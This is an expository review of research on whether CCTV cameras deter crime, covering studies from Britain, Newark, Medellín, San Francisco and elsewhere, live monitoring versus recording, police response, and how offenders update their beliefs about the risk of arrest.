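Some schemes may have failed because they were badly planned or run. Gill and Spriggs (2005), in *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, looked closely at this in their evaluation of 13 projects from a British government programme that had £170 million for 684 CCTV projects. Only two of the 13 showed a significant fall in crime. Crime rose in seven areas, though Gill and Spriggs did not blame the cameras.

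Problems often began when towns bid for funds because they were available for CCTV, without asking whether cameras suited their problem. Some towns distorted their crime statistics to support the bid. Many projects had no clear objectives, and some town centres wanted systems to catch up with their neighbours. Only five of the 13 projects appointed a manager with experience of CCTV, and many relied on technical consultants whose work nobody was qualified to check.

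Only seven projects had a structured procedure for deciding where to put the cameras. Gaffney and colleagues mention that planners positioned some cameras in winter, and leaves blocked their view in summer. Several systems performed poorly at night. Some cameras turned automatically between views, so people who later reviewed the recordings found that the camera had turned away partway through an incident.

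Six of the 13 control rooms were staffed for less than 24 hours a day. Operators depended on the public and the police to tell them where to look, but few messages came in or went out. A police radio in the control room helped, because operators could then find an incident at least as quickly as officers on the street.

Gill and Spriggs could not link any of these faults to the disappointing results. Most of the faults were present to some degree everywhere, and 13 systems are too few to separate their effects. Camera coverage had the strongest link, but its correlation of 0.51 with the reduction in crime was not statistically significant. The College of Policing cites a review of 13 English schemes in which the link was significant, so its significance may depend on the method of analysis.

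According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, a 2007 reanalysis by Farrington, Gill and colleagues found that the cameras reduced crime only in car parks and were particularly effective with improved lighting. This fits the pooled results, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction was due to the lighting.

### Planned and impulsive offences

Gill and Spriggs also found that premeditated crimes such as car theft were more likely to fall than impulsive ones such as drunken offences. The rational-choice theory would predict this, since someone who plans a crime has time to think about being caught. But car theft was falling across the country in those years and recorded violence was rising, so part of the difference would have appeared without cameras.

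The natural experiments in Alexandrie's review are better evidence because they had fairer comparison areas. In Medellín, property crime fell by 27 percent, but homicide and assault did not change significantly. In San Francisco, property crime fell but violent crime did not. None of the studies found a decline in violence overall, or in homicide, assault or sexual offences.

Robbery is violent, but people commit it for gain. It fell after cameras were installed in Montevideo and, under some statistical models, at the central Stockholm stations, but not in San Francisco. This gives some support to the idea that whether cameras work depends more on the offender's motive than on whether the crime involves violence.

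Another possible explanation is that cameras increase the recording of crime, as they may have done in Cambridge, and especially the recording of violence. An operator may notice a fight that nobody would have reported, whereas the owner of a stolen car usually reports the theft anyway. Alexandrie cites research suggesting that extra police increase recorded violence in this way. If cameras do too, they may prevent more violence than police figures show. Alexandrie finds the explanation based on planning at least equally plausible, and suggests that researchers check police figures against other sources. The surveys in Gill and Spriggs's study did not settle the question, because they showed no statistically significant changes in the share of people who had been victims of crime.

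The clearest counterexample to the theory that cameras mainly deter planned crimes comes from Swedish football stadiums, where incidents of spectators throwing coins, bottles and lighters onto the pitch fell by about 65 percent with cameras. Priks compared 13 stadiums that got their cameras at different times because of delays in permits and equipment. Throwing a lighter takes little planning, yet the fall was larger than in any of the street studies. The data come from referees' reports, which may be subjective, but referees seem unlikely to have stopped noticing two thirds of the incidents.

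So people can respond to cameras even when they are excited and angry. But unlike people on a street at closing time, spectators at a stadium come in through a few gates, stay in view for a couple of hours, and know that the club wants to identify anyone who throws a bottle. Impulsive acts may be easier to deter where the risk of being identified is that obvious.

### Licence-plate readers

Fixed licence-plate readers are roadside cameras that check passing vehicles against a list of wanted ones. Studying them tests how well surveillance works against a planned crime whose target is easy to identify. In 2026 a group of criminologists, all former police officers, described their working paper on these readers in City Journal, a magazine published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. They believe the paper is the first rigorous evaluation of fixed networks.

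The researchers used one large vendor's records to find the month when each of 216 American police agencies activated its first license plate reader. They compared these agencies with about 1,800 others serving populations of similar size. In the year after activation, vehicle thefts fell by about 11 percent relative to the comparison agencies. Other property crime did not fall by as much, so a general decline in crime is an unlikely explanation.

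The share of vehicle thefts that the police solved rose by about 16 percent, but the rise began in the last months before activation. The researchers attribute this early rise to wider pushes against vehicle theft, which often include buying readers, so the readers can't account for the whole increase. Such a push could also explain some of the fall in thefts, and comparison with other property crime can't rule this out if the campaign was aimed specifically at car thieves. Regression to the mean could also have contributed, if some departments bought readers after an unusually bad year.

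The actual risk of arrest remained low. American police solved 8.2 percent of reported vehicle thefts in 2023, and a 16 percent increase in that rate would bring it to about 9.5 percent. If the plate readers deterred thieves, it was probably because thieves overestimated the risk or because stolen cars became harder to use.

Two older randomised experiments tested number-plate readers mounted on patrol cars. Neither found a fall in thefts, although the one in Arizona led to more arrests and more recovered vehicles. Those readers moved around with a few officers, while a fixed reader monitors the same road all the time. The 11 percent estimate is also consistent with the Washington car-park trial, which was too small to detect an effect of that size.

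### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

The effects of place and crime type are hard to separate because most crime in car parks is car crime. Welsh and Farrington found in 2008 that the fall in vehicle crime came largely from the car-park schemes. Comparing crimes within a single scheme avoids this problem because the cameras and surroundings are the same. The Medellín study made this comparison and gives good reason to think that cameras reduce recorded theft more than recorded violence. It can't show whether planning or reporting causes the difference.

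Few entrances may also help, because a camera at an entrance records everyone who comes in. Gill and Spriggs found signs that CCTV worked better at sites with limited and controlled access. The stadiums fit this idea. The Washington cameras stood at the exits of car parks, but nobody used the pictures and the cameras had no measurable effect, so a good position is evidently not enough by itself.

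Ease of identification could explain the results for both stadiums and licence-plate readers. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared places where cameras could identify people with otherwise similar places where they could not.

The advantage of combining several measures has the best statistical support. To find out what the cameras contribute, though, researchers would have to assign car parks at random to cameras, to better lighting and fences, to both, or to neither. Welsh and Farrington's rule of thumb is 50 sites in each group, so the trial would need 200 car parks, four times as many as the Washington trial had.

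## Do cameras deter if nobody responds?

Nobody watched the cameras in Washington's commuter car parks, and car crime there did not fall. The 2019 review found a similar pattern across its evaluations. For actively monitored schemes, where someone watches live, Gaffney and colleagues report a relative effect size of 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.27, 54 evaluations), or about 15 percent less crime. For passive schemes, where people look at the footage later, if at all, the effect size was 1.02 (0.95 to 1.08), a fall of 2 percent that could easily be chance.

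Cameras in Medellín and San Francisco seem to have reduced crime with very little or no live monitoring. The review's comparison also gives less support than it first appears to for the conclusion that cameras need someone watching them.

### Watched schemes were mostly British

The gap between 1.17 and 1.02 is probably not due to chance. By the review's own test, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand, though the published confidence intervals imply a figure nearer one in a hundred. But towns, not researchers, chose which schemes had live monitoring, and the towns that chose it differed in other ways.

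The most obvious difference is the country. Of the 34 British evaluations, 30 covered actively monitored schemes, and the other four didn't specify the type of monitoring. British schemes averaged 1.26 overall, and they include nearly all the schemes that combined cameras with several other measures.

As a rough calculation, suppose the 30 British active schemes also averaged 1.26 and every evaluation had the same weight. The other 24 active schemes would then have averaged about 1.07, which is 6 or 7 percent less crime, compared with 2 percent less for the passive schemes. So most of the apparent benefit of live monitoring may come from something else about British schemes, such as the fences and guards.

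We also can't tell much about the response from the label "active". The English control rooms that could only ring the emergency number would count as active. The same researchers' 2020 review found the biggest reductions where security personnel operated the cameras, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. That would fit the idea that response matters, because security staff can often walk over and deal with trouble. But they may also work mostly at enclosed sites like car parks, where cameras did best anyway.

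### What went wrong in Newark's control room

Newark, New Jersey, began installing cameras in 2007 and eventually had 146. Two operators worked each shift, so each eventually had 73 cameras to watch. According to *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (Piza, Caplan and colleagues, 2014), operators reported an average of 26.84 incidents a week in the first 19 weeks, and the police took an average of 9.47 enforcement actions a week, such as arrests. Once the system had 146 cameras, the weekly averages fell to 2.11 incidents and 1.22 enforcement actions.

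Having too many screens can explain only part of this. An operator with more cameras is less likely to be watching the right one, but two operators should still notice about as many incidents in total as before, unless the new cameras cover much quieter streets. In Newark, the total number of incidents noticed fell by 92 percent.

Discouragement probably explains the rest. Operators' reports went into the same dispatch queue as emergency calls, and the police dealt with the most serious calls first. Operators told interviewers that they routinely left incidents unreported because the queue was so long. One said that by the time a car arrived, the people involved would "be long gone". The share of reports that led to police action rose from about 35 to 58 percent, as one would expect if operators had stopped reporting incidents they thought the police would ignore or reach too late.

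Operators elsewhere behaved similarly. In Oslo they stopped reporting street drug deals because the police were more interested in traffickers, and a British operator let a shoplifter carry on because there were too few staff to respond. In these cases, a low chance of response (r) also lowered the chance of detection (d). Reviewers at an AI company could likewise stop reporting misuse if their reports rarely led to action.

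Newark's cameras had live monitoring but very little response, and they did little to reduce crime. CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice's register of evaluated programmes, rates them ineffective. One study compared 73 camera areas with 73 randomly placed comparison areas and found no significant difference in shootings, car thefts or thefts from cars. A later study with more closely matched comparison areas found fewer car thefts, but no significant change in thefts from cars or in violence.

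### A trial with two police cars on call

The Newark researchers then tested whether a fast response would make the cameras more effective. They grouped cameras with overlapping or adjoining views into schemes, and selected 38 schemes in the middle of the city, with a total of 64 cameras. They sorted these schemes into 19 pairs with similar numbers of calls to the police about violence, disorder and drugs in the previous summer. They then randomly assigned one scheme from each pair to the treatment group.

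The trial ran for eleven weeks in the summer of 2011, from Wednesday to Saturday between 8 pm and midnight. During these shifts, an extra operator watched only the treatment cameras. Two patrol cars were assigned only to respond to what this operator saw, and the operator could radio the cars' supervisor directly instead of joining the dispatch queue. The cars were unmarked and patrolled the whole area, so that any effect would not come just from police being more visible. The usual two operators watched the control cameras and sent their reports through the dispatch queue.

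The response improved. The experimental operators reported 74 incidents, and the police acted on 64 of them, making 39 arrests. In the same areas a year earlier, there had been four reports and four police actions.

The table shows rate ratios for calls to the police, comparing treatment areas with control areas after adjusting for the previous year's calls. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment, unlike with the relative effect size. Asterisks mark the results that Piza and colleagues counted as significant.

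| Type of call | During the shifts | Whole days with a shift | All eleven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.52* | 0.60* | 0.78 |
| Disorder | 0.51* | 0.67 | 0.59* |
| Drugs | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

During the shifts, violence and disorder were about half of what the model would have predicted without the extra operator and cars. These effects are much larger than the review's average of 12 percent, and they are probably overestimates.

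These results are based on small numbers of calls. Violent calls during the shifts fell from 40 to 25 in the treatment areas and rose from 21 to 34 in the control areas. By chance, the treatment areas had started with almost twice as many, so the two groups would probably have moved closer together anyway. The model adjusts for this, but the result depends heavily on how well it does so. Over the full eleven weeks, the treatment areas had slightly more violent calls (130 against 123) and disorder calls (210 against 195) than the control areas.

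Disorder during the shifts also fell only relative to the control areas. Calls rose from 40 to 45 in the treatment areas and from 22 to 48 in the control areas. In the streets just outside the treatment areas, disorder increased by enough to cancel out the gain.

The trial had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so Piza and colleagues used a 10 percent significance threshold instead of the usual 5 percent, and then corrected for repeated testing. In a trial this small, an effect usually has to look larger than it is to be significant. If the extra operator and cars did reduce violence, the true reduction was probably well below 48 percent.

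Three quarters of the operators' reports concerned drugs, so dealers faced the greatest increase in risk, yet calls about drugs did not clearly fall. Piza and colleagues suggest that the police may have prevented violence and disorder around the drug markets without closing them. In that case, some of the benefit may have come from interruption or incapacitation, since someone who has been arrested can't get into a fight later that night. The trial can't show how much of the effect, if any, was deterrence.

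Both groups had cameras, so the trial tested adding an operator and two police cars to an existing camera system. It doesn't show what the cameras contributed, or whether the operator would have achieved anything without the cars. The experimental operators were also new to the work, and may have been more alert than colleagues who had done it for years. Despite these limits, the trial is reasonable evidence that a fast response makes watched cameras more useful, though not that cameras have no effect without a response.

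A later cost-benefit analysis found the arrangement highly cost-effective for a city that already had cameras. When the analysis included the cost of the camera system, it found some evidence of a modest overall saving, but the police, the courts and the prisons would each have spent more than they saved. The analysis relied on the trial's estimates of crime prevented, so it overstates the savings if those estimates are too high.

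### Baltimore, Chicago and Washington

La Vigne, Lowry and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating the Use of Public Surveillance Cameras for Crime Control and Prevention*, studied three cities that monitored their cameras differently. In downtown Baltimore, retired police officers watched the feeds around the clock. In Chicago, any police officer could open a live feed on a desktop computer, but few people had the sole job of watching. To protect privacy, Washington allowed live monitoring in only one control room, with an officer of at least lieutenant's rank present. Usually one person watched four or five of the city's 73 cameras.

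The percentages below come from the study's monthly crime counts, using the same ratio as the pooled reviews.

| Area | Live monitoring | Crime relative to comparison area |
|---|---|---|
| Greenmount, Baltimore | Less than downtown | 9% less |
| Tri-District, Baltimore | Less than downtown | 31% less |
| North Avenue, Baltimore | Less than downtown | No significant change |
| Humboldt Park, Chicago | Varied | 14% less |
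| West Garfield Park, Chicago | Varied | No significant change |
| Washington | Tightly restricted | No significant change |

Downtown Baltimore is missing from the table because its result has no comparison area. Total crime there fell by 25 percent, but it fell by 30 percent in the surrounding streets outside the cameras' view. That could be diffusion of benefits, or the city centre may have been getting safer for other reasons.

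La Vigne and colleagues conclude that cameras can reduce crime when people actively monitor them. The differences between cities support this, since Washington had the tightest limits on monitoring and saw no effect. CrimeSolutions rates Baltimore's cameras as promising, but based on one study. Monitoring doesn't explain the differences within Baltimore and Chicago very well. In Chicago, cameras reduced crime in Humboldt Park but not in West Garfield Park, although both were in the same police district under the same commanders.

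Humboldt Park had about 53 cameras per square mile, compared with 36 in West Garfield Park. La Vigne and colleagues also mention a community advocate who said that people in West Garfield Park didn't think the police were watching. This is only one person's account, and offenders may not believe what other residents believe. Still, it raises the possibility that deterrence depends on whether people believe someone is watching.

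### More cameras, no more operators

Medellín, Colombia, greatly expanded its camera system without hiring anyone to watch the new cameras. In 2013 officials chose 587 sites but didn't rank them. Over the next two years the city put up 448 cameras, in an order that depended largely on permits, power and internet connections. As in the Stockholm subway, sites that didn't have cameras yet are a fairly good comparison for those that did. Twelve operators worked each shift throughout, so the number of cameras per operator rose from about 32 to 69.

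Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, divided the area around the cameras into squares 70 metres across. Compared with squares that had no camera nearby, reported crime fell by 19 percent in squares within 120 metres of a working camera, which is roughly as far as the operators could see clearly. It fell by 26 percent in squares within 60 metres.

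Violent crime fell too, by 26 percent, compared with 17 percent for property crime. Alexandrie's review used an earlier analysis of the same programme, which found no significant change in homicide or assault. The newer result makes Medellín much weaker evidence that cameras work mainly against theft.

Arrests near the cameras did not change significantly. Gómez and colleagues infer that the cameras deterred people, since the police were apparently not removing more offenders from the streets. This is probably right, but the risk of arrest may still have risen. If crime falls by 19 percent and arrests hold steady, arrests per crime rise. The best estimate was that arrests fell by about 4 percent, which would mean roughly 17 percent more arrests per reported crime, though with a lot of uncertainty.

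Operators also monitored the new cameras, and eight of the twelve on each shift were police personnel. The city had other ways to speed up its response, including GPS tracking of patrols. Nobody in the control room could see a site until it got a camera, and after that there was at least a small chance that someone was looking. So Medellín shows that cameras can reduce crime even when operators are badly overstretched, but it doesn't show that response is unimportant.

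Gómez and colleagues also estimate that $10,000 spent on a camera in Medellín would prevent 0.68 crimes over five years, compared with 0.74 if it were spent on extra police patrols. But the camera estimate covers only one square, and a circle with a radius of 120 metres covers about nine. Including all nine would raise the estimate to about six crimes, making the camera much cheaper per crime prevented. That assumes the effect lasts for five years, which is doubtful if it depends on people overestimating the risk.

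### San Francisco's unwatched cameras

San Francisco comes closer to a test of cameras without any response. The city decided against live monitoring to protect privacy, so its 71 cameras only recorded. CITRIS's *San Francisco Community Safety Camera Program* (2008), an evaluation by a University of California research centre, analysed almost 60,000 crime reports from 2005 to early 2008. Property crime fell by 24 percent within 100 feet of the cameras. The fall was about 30 percent for crimes in public places, while indoor property crime showed no such pattern, as one would expect if the cameras were responsible.

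The whole reduction was in larceny, which includes pickpocketing, purse snatching and theft from cars. The evaluation found no effect on violence, drug offences, prostitution or vandalism.

The cameras added very little to thieves' real risk of punishment. In about three years, the police requested footage 120 times, and it helped them charge a suspect in six cases. The pictures were often too poor to identify anyone, especially at night, though investigators found the footage useful for working out the order of events.

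This result is hard to reconcile with the 2 percent average for passive schemes. But CITRIS counted crimes very close to the cameras and found no matching fall in the streets just beyond. Evaluations that count crime over a wider area could easily miss such a local effect.

### When is belief enough?

Both sets of findings make sense if seeing a camera changes people's beliefs about the risk of being caught, and a response keeps those beliefs accurate. The criminologist Nick Tilley made this argument about car parks in 1993. If cameras raise the perceived risk without raising the real one, offenders may eventually learn they can safely carry on.

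Offenders who test the risk more often should find out sooner that nobody responds. Suppose a drug dealer thinks working in view of a camera carries a one-in-five chance of arrest each evening. If that were true, the dealer would get through ten evenings without arrest only about 11 percent of the time, so ten quiet evenings are good reason to think the estimate was too high. Someone who steals from a car there twice learns much less, because a thief facing the same risk would get away with it both times 64 percent of the time. Someone who stays away because of the camera learns nothing about the risk.

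This could explain why unwatched cameras in San Francisco reduced theft but not drug dealing or prostitution, which often bring the same people back to the same corner. A police inspector there told the CITRIS researchers that the cameras didn't deter offenders, who saw that nobody arrested them when they kept offending. The inspector may well have been right about the people the police dealt with most often, even if the cameras deterred some occasional thieves.

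This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. In the Newark trial, dealers faced a real risk, yet drug calls didn't clearly fall. The 39 arrests may have been too few for most dealers to notice. In Medellín, the cameras' effect grew in the months after installation, even though offenders should have been learning how rarely anyone was watching. The study's crime data end in July 2015, a little over two years after the first new camera was installed, so they can't rule out that the effect faded later.

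A better experiment would use the same cameras and signs at every site with a camera, and vary only the monitoring and police response. Researchers could randomly assign sites to have no camera, a camera that only records, a camera with live monitoring and ordinary dispatch, or a camera with live monitoring and police on call. They would need a much larger trial than Newark's, and would have to follow the sites for several years and ask people nearby, including known offenders, what they thought the risk was. If recording alone reduced crime as much as a fast response, and kept doing so, then believing they might be caught would be enough to deter people. If the effect of recording faded while the effect of the fast response lasted, Tilley would be right.

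Medellín may already have the data for a cheaper test. Its 383 older cameras stayed in place while the number of cameras per operator doubled, so operators had much less time for each one. Compared with crime in places without cameras, crime near the older cameras should have risen if live monitoring deters people, and stayed about the same if people respond only to the sight of a camera.

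## Do offenders notice cameras, and how long does the effect last?

Many offenders notice cameras and carry on anyway, though in one large Australian survey almost a quarter of those who had noticed a camera gave up the crime. How long this effect lasts is less certain. In theory it should fade where the police rarely catch anyone, but in an eleven-year study of Newark's cameras, the effect on car theft became clear only in the third and fourth years, and then faded.

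### What offenders say

Gill and Loveday interviewed 77 men in five British prisons, all of whom had committed theft or fraud. Thirty-two discussed an offence at a place with CCTV, and only two, both young shoplifters, thought the cameras had made it harder. Most of the men did not expect cameras to lead to their arrest, and saw it as bad luck if that happened. Men who knew that CCTV had helped to catch or identify them took it more seriously. According to Piza and colleagues, the prisoners worried more about the police, and whether officers could respond to what a camera showed, than about the cameras. Twenty-six of the men discussed card fraud, so the sample included people who plan their crimes, whom cameras ought to deter most.

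In 1996, Short and Ditton interviewed 30 offenders in Airdrie, which had one of Scotland's first CCTV schemes. Most were on probation or doing community service and had committed the kind of minor public-order offences that town-centre cameras often film. Their opinions of the cameras and reactions to them varied so much that Short and Ditton found few clear patterns.

Neither study can show how many people cameras deter. Suppose 100 people think about stealing from a shop and a camera puts off 60 of them. A researcher who later interviews the other 40 will hear that the camera made no difference, although it prevented most of the thefts. Asking about particular offences makes this worse, because any offence committed in front of a camera is one the camera failed to deter.

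*Police detainee perspectives on CCTV* (Willis, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) partly avoided this problem by surveying 899 adults in Australian police custody about crimes they had attempted, which could include ones they abandoned. Of these, 376 had been aware of a camera while attempting a crime in a public place, and 360 of them described how they reacted.

| Reaction to the camera | Detainees | Share |
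|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 139 | 39% |
| Tried to get around the camera | 107 | 30% |
| Gave up the crime | 84 | 23% |
| Felt anxious or upset | 11 | 3% |
| Other | 19 | 5% |

Some offenders who did not change their behavior in response to cameras had been drunk or on drugs, or were stealing food because they were hungry. Others reasoned that nobody would check the recording unless the police had already caught them. That would have been nearly correct in San Francisco, where the police rarely asked for footage.

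The 23 percent who gave up is close to the fall of about a quarter in the better street studies, but the survey counts people rather than crimes, so someone who steals every day has the same weight as someone who tried once. Some of the 84 may have committed the crime somewhere else. But the survey misses anyone whom cameras deterred so well that police never had a reason to arrest them.

About seven in ten of all the detainees thought CCTV prevented crime at least a little, a much more favourable view than that of the British prisoners. Willis and colleagues suggest that people may believe cameras deter others while expecting to evade them themselves. The detainees named assault most often as a crime that cameras prevent, although the crime figures give little support for this. They may just have been repeating a common belief, so their answers about their own behaviour are more useful.

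### Making surveillance more obvious

About four in ten of the detainees who had attempted a crime in public had not been aware of a camera, though in some cases there may not have been one. Shops try to make surveillance more noticeable by installing camera domes in the aisles or public-view monitors, which show customers the camera's live picture. Hayes and Downs (2011), in *Controlling Retail Theft with CCTV Domes, CCTV Public View Monitors*, used a randomised trial in 47 shops to test the domes, the monitors and hard plastic boxes that protect goods.

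All three measures had positive results. The 73 percent fall in razor-blade theft that Alexandrie reports comes from this trial. The plastic boxes make stealing harder whether or not a thief expects to be watched, so their success suggests that a shop can reduce theft without changing anyone's beliefs about the risk of arrest.

Signs can change behaviour even without a camera. *The role of publicity in crime prevention* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) describes a study by Corbett and Simon in which speed-camera warnings were put up where there were no cameras. About half of the drivers surveyed said they had slowed down because they thought they were more likely to be caught. This is fairly direct evidence that perceived risk affects behaviour, although drivers may exaggerate how much they slow down.

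In *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012) put pictures of staring eyes, with a written warning, above bicycle racks at three places on a university campus to deter theft. Over the next year, thefts fell by 62 percent at those racks and rose by 65 percent on the rest of the campus. The relative effect size would be about 4.3 (1.65/0.38), compared with 1.59 for cameras in car parks.

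That ratio greatly exaggerates the benefit if the thieves moved to other racks, because each theft that moved lowers one count and raises the other. Nettle and colleagues also chose racks with a lot of theft, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean. Since the eyes and the warning were on the same sign, the study can't separate their effects.

The idea of using eyes came from research suggesting that people behave better when they see a picture of eyes, even though they know a picture can't watch them. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* describes an early experiment in which people paid more for tea and coffee at an honesty box when the picture above it showed eyes instead of flowers. But the paper's own study found that such pictures had no effect on how much people gave to charity online.

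Other attempts to find the effect have failed too. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, 355 people played a game in which they decided how much money to share, and pictures of eyes did not make them more generous. Participants who had to choose in public felt more observed but gave no more than the others, so even feeling watched may not change what people do.

Watching eyes may be better at discouraging bad behaviour than at encouraging good behaviour such as generosity. According to *Big brother*, a meta-analysis found that watching eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 percent, compared with 16 percent for cameras. These figures don't show that a poster works better than CCTV, because the 16 percent matches Welsh and Farrington's average for recorded crime, while experiments with eyes have often measured things like littering. *“Watching Eyes” Triggers Third-Party Punishment* cites an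 experiment in which eyes did not reduce dishonesty. Because so many replications have failed, the 35 percent is probably too high.

### When crime falls before the cameras arrive

People can also hear about a measure before it exists. *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, by Smith, Clarke and Pease, covers projects at 211 sites. Records from 52 of them were detailed enough to show when crime began to fall, and at 22 of those 52 it fell before the project started. In the English town of Burnley, crime began to fall a month before the first camera went up. Most of the decline came with the first few cameras, and the last three quarters of the cameras made little further difference.

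Smith and colleagues list ten possible explanations for these early falls, and publicity is only one of them. Others include regression to the mean, the time of year, police officers starting work on the project before its official launch, and the presence of workers installing equipment, which may discourage crime. Only seven of the 22 cases had enough information to suggest a particular cause. Some projects would have seen an early fall by chance, since crime goes up and down anyway.

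Bowers and Johnson had better data, from 42 schemes to reduce burglary in the north of England and the Midlands. They compared burglary in each scheme's area with burglary in the rest of the same police force's area, which should remove most seasonal changes. Relative to the comparison areas, burglary was clearly lower in the quarter before the schemes started than in the previous seven quarters. It was already about as low as its average over the two years after the schemes began.

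Bowers and Johnson think publicity is the most likely reason, because many schemes advertised before they started. In the 21 northern schemes, increases in publicity were associated with falls in burglary, after allowing for spending and for the trend in the surrounding area. But the researchers who visited these schemes rated those with separate publicity campaigns as better run in almost every respect. Good management could have produced both the publicity and the fall in burglary. It would help to know whether the schemes that advertised early also had the largest early falls.

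Whatever the cause, a fall in crime before a scheme officially starts can make a successful scheme look less effective, because it lowers the "before" figure and shrinks the measured reduction. When Bowers and Johnson left the last quarter out of the "before" period, their estimate of burglaries prevented rose by about 10 percent. When they also counted the early fall as a benefit, the estimate was more than 50 percent higher than the standard one.

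Publicity can work this quickly because offenders act on how likely they think they are to be caught. A newspaper report can raise that perceived chance on the day it appears, whereas the real chance rises only once there are working cameras and people to respond. The perceived chance can also fall while the real chance remains elevated. *Using Computer Models to Predict Prevention Policy Outcomes* describes special patrols in Stockton, California, that raised the risk of arrest for drink-driving almost tenfold. Alcohol-related crashes fell after the news media covered the patrols, then rose when the coverage died down, although the real risk of arrest was still higher than before. By the end of the three-year programme, crashes were back at their earlier level.

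Enforcement may deter few people if they don't hear about it, but publicity probably needs some enforcement behind it. Smith and colleagues describe a police operation with decoy cars in Stockton, England, where vehicle crime fell further once the police publicised the operation. They suspect the publicity worked because earlier arrests had made it believable. General advertising seems to do less. Riley and Mayhew (1980) concluded that crime prevention campaigns had difficulty convincing people that the risk of detection was high enough to matter, and recommended using publicity mainly to support other measures.

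Smith and colleagues also propose testing how much the police could rely on announcements of decoy cars while using very few real ones. They acknowledge that this would involve lying or exaggerating. Even if the public accepted that, the bluff would work only until offenders found out.

### How offenders revise their estimates

*Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) measured how much an arrest changes someone's idea of the risk of being caught. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) describes the project that collected the data. Interviewers followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after their convictions, asking about their crimes and how they saw the risks.

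In a Bayesian model, people start with an estimate of their chance of being caught and adjust it based on new evidence, here the share of their recent crimes that led to arrest. For someone who had committed one crime, being arrested rather than getting away with it raised the perceived chance of being caught by 6.3 percent. Loughran and colleagues later reported an increase of about 5 percent. By either figure, a single arrest changes beliefs only slightly. Undetected crimes lower the estimate.

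Suppose an offender estimates the risk of arrest from 15 past crimes, six of which led to arrest, and so puts it at 40 percent. If the next crime leads to arrest, the estimate rises to 7/16, or 44 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 6/16, or 37.5 percent. For someone with 100 past crimes and 40 arrests, one more crime changes the estimate by less than a percentage point either way. Anwar and Loughran found that experienced offenders did respond less to an arrest.

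Small changes in perceived risk can still add up. Loughran and colleagues found that young people who thought the risk was below about 30 percent did not offend less when their estimate rose. Between 30 and 90 percent, a higher perceived risk went with less offending. In the example, six unpunished crimes in a row would lower the less experienced person's estimate from 40 percent to 6/21, or 29 percent, where the risk may no longer deter them. If the real chance of arrest for each crime were 8 percent, roughly the share of vehicle thefts that American police solve, about 60 percent of people would commit six crimes without being arrested.

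The 30 percent threshold is uncertain. It comes from teenagers with serious convictions, and people can't report such probabilities very precisely. The researchers also did not assign anyone a level of perceived risk, so some other difference between the teenagers could explain part of the pattern.

Uncertainty about the risk of being caught may also deter people. Perceived risk did more to deter young people from crimes committed for money when they were less sure of it, at least if they thought the risk was fairly low. Loughran and colleagues suggest that the police could use this by varying where they patrol and which crimes they target, without hiring more officers.

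It is less clear how far an arrest for one kind of crime affects beliefs about others. In Anwar and Loughran's article, an arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of being caught for crimes committed for money, though perhaps by a little less. The later report says that an arrest seems to change beliefs only about the same type of crime. The article is the better guide because it is the original analysis.

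### Does the effect fade?

If offenders learn in this way, cameras should gradually lose their effect wherever sanctions are rare. Beck and Willis, in *Context-Specific Measures of CCTV Effectiveness in the Retail Sector*, found some evidence of this in 15 British fashion shops. Three shops had security staff watching the cameras all the time, six had a manager who watched when there was time, and six had dummy cameras. All had monitors at the entrances. The table shows the change in the number of items lost each week.

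| Type of monitoring | After three months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 40% fewer | 26% fewer |
| Manager, when free | 17% fewer | 32% more |
| Dummy cameras | 20% fewer | 9% more |
| All shops | 28% fewer | 1% fewer |

Even dummy cameras reduced losses at first, but only the shops with full-time monitoring still had lower losses after six months, which looks like what Tilley predicted. However, the study had no comparison shops without cameras, and only ten of the 15 shops completed it. The losses found by stock counts also include goods that staff stole or that went missing by accident.

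A bigger problem is that Beck and Willis's other measure shows the opposite. After six months, losses as a share of sales had risen 38 percent in the shops with full-time monitoring and fallen 18 and 27 percent in the other two groups. The value of lost goods in the fully monitored shops fell 26 percent, so the two measures could both be right only if sales there had dropped by almost half. Without an explanation for this discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that cameras lose their effect and even weaker evidence that full-time monitoring prevents that loss.

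Beck and Willis suggest that thieves got used to the cameras and stopped noticing them, or that staff became less vigilant because they trusted the equipment. They recommend changing the signs regularly and moving the cameras. That might help if thieves no longer notice the cameras, but probably not for long if they have learned that nobody responds.

Tilley's study of car parks found that some camera systems became less effective over time. Brown (1997) notes that the very few arrests in these car parks may have weakened the long-term effect. He also mentions a recommendation to publicise the cameras' role in catching suspects, though there is little to publicise if such cases are rare.

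The Newark cameras have the longest follow-up. In *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025) tracked crime for eleven years. They compared the camera areas with a microsynthetic control, a set of many small areas weighted so that together they resembled the camera areas before installation. The reduction in car theft was not statistically significant in the first two years (p = 0.08), was significant in years three and four, and later faded.

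Piza and colleagues call this a "sleeper effect" and suggest that cameras may need a long time to start deterring people. This is possible, but a change from p = 0.08 to a significant result doesn't show that the effect grew. The reduction could have been the same size in both periods but easier to distinguish from chance in the second. Piza and colleagues also analysed several types of crime over several periods, which makes it more likely that one result would be significant by chance.

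If the delay was real, offenders may have been slow to learn about the cameras and then slow to learn their limits. At first, few car thieves would have known about the cameras or met anyone the cameras had helped catch. Later, more of them would have discovered how rarely the police responded. Offenders' beliefs about the risk can also outlast enforcement. Smith and colleagues cite a review by Sherman which found that crime stayed low after police crackdowns ended, for about as long as the crackdowns had lasted.

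In Medellín, the cameras' effect grew over about two years, but the study ended too early to show whether it later faded, as it did in Newark. Most of the evaluations behind the 12 percent average were also too short to show this, since they followed their schemes for only about seventeen months.

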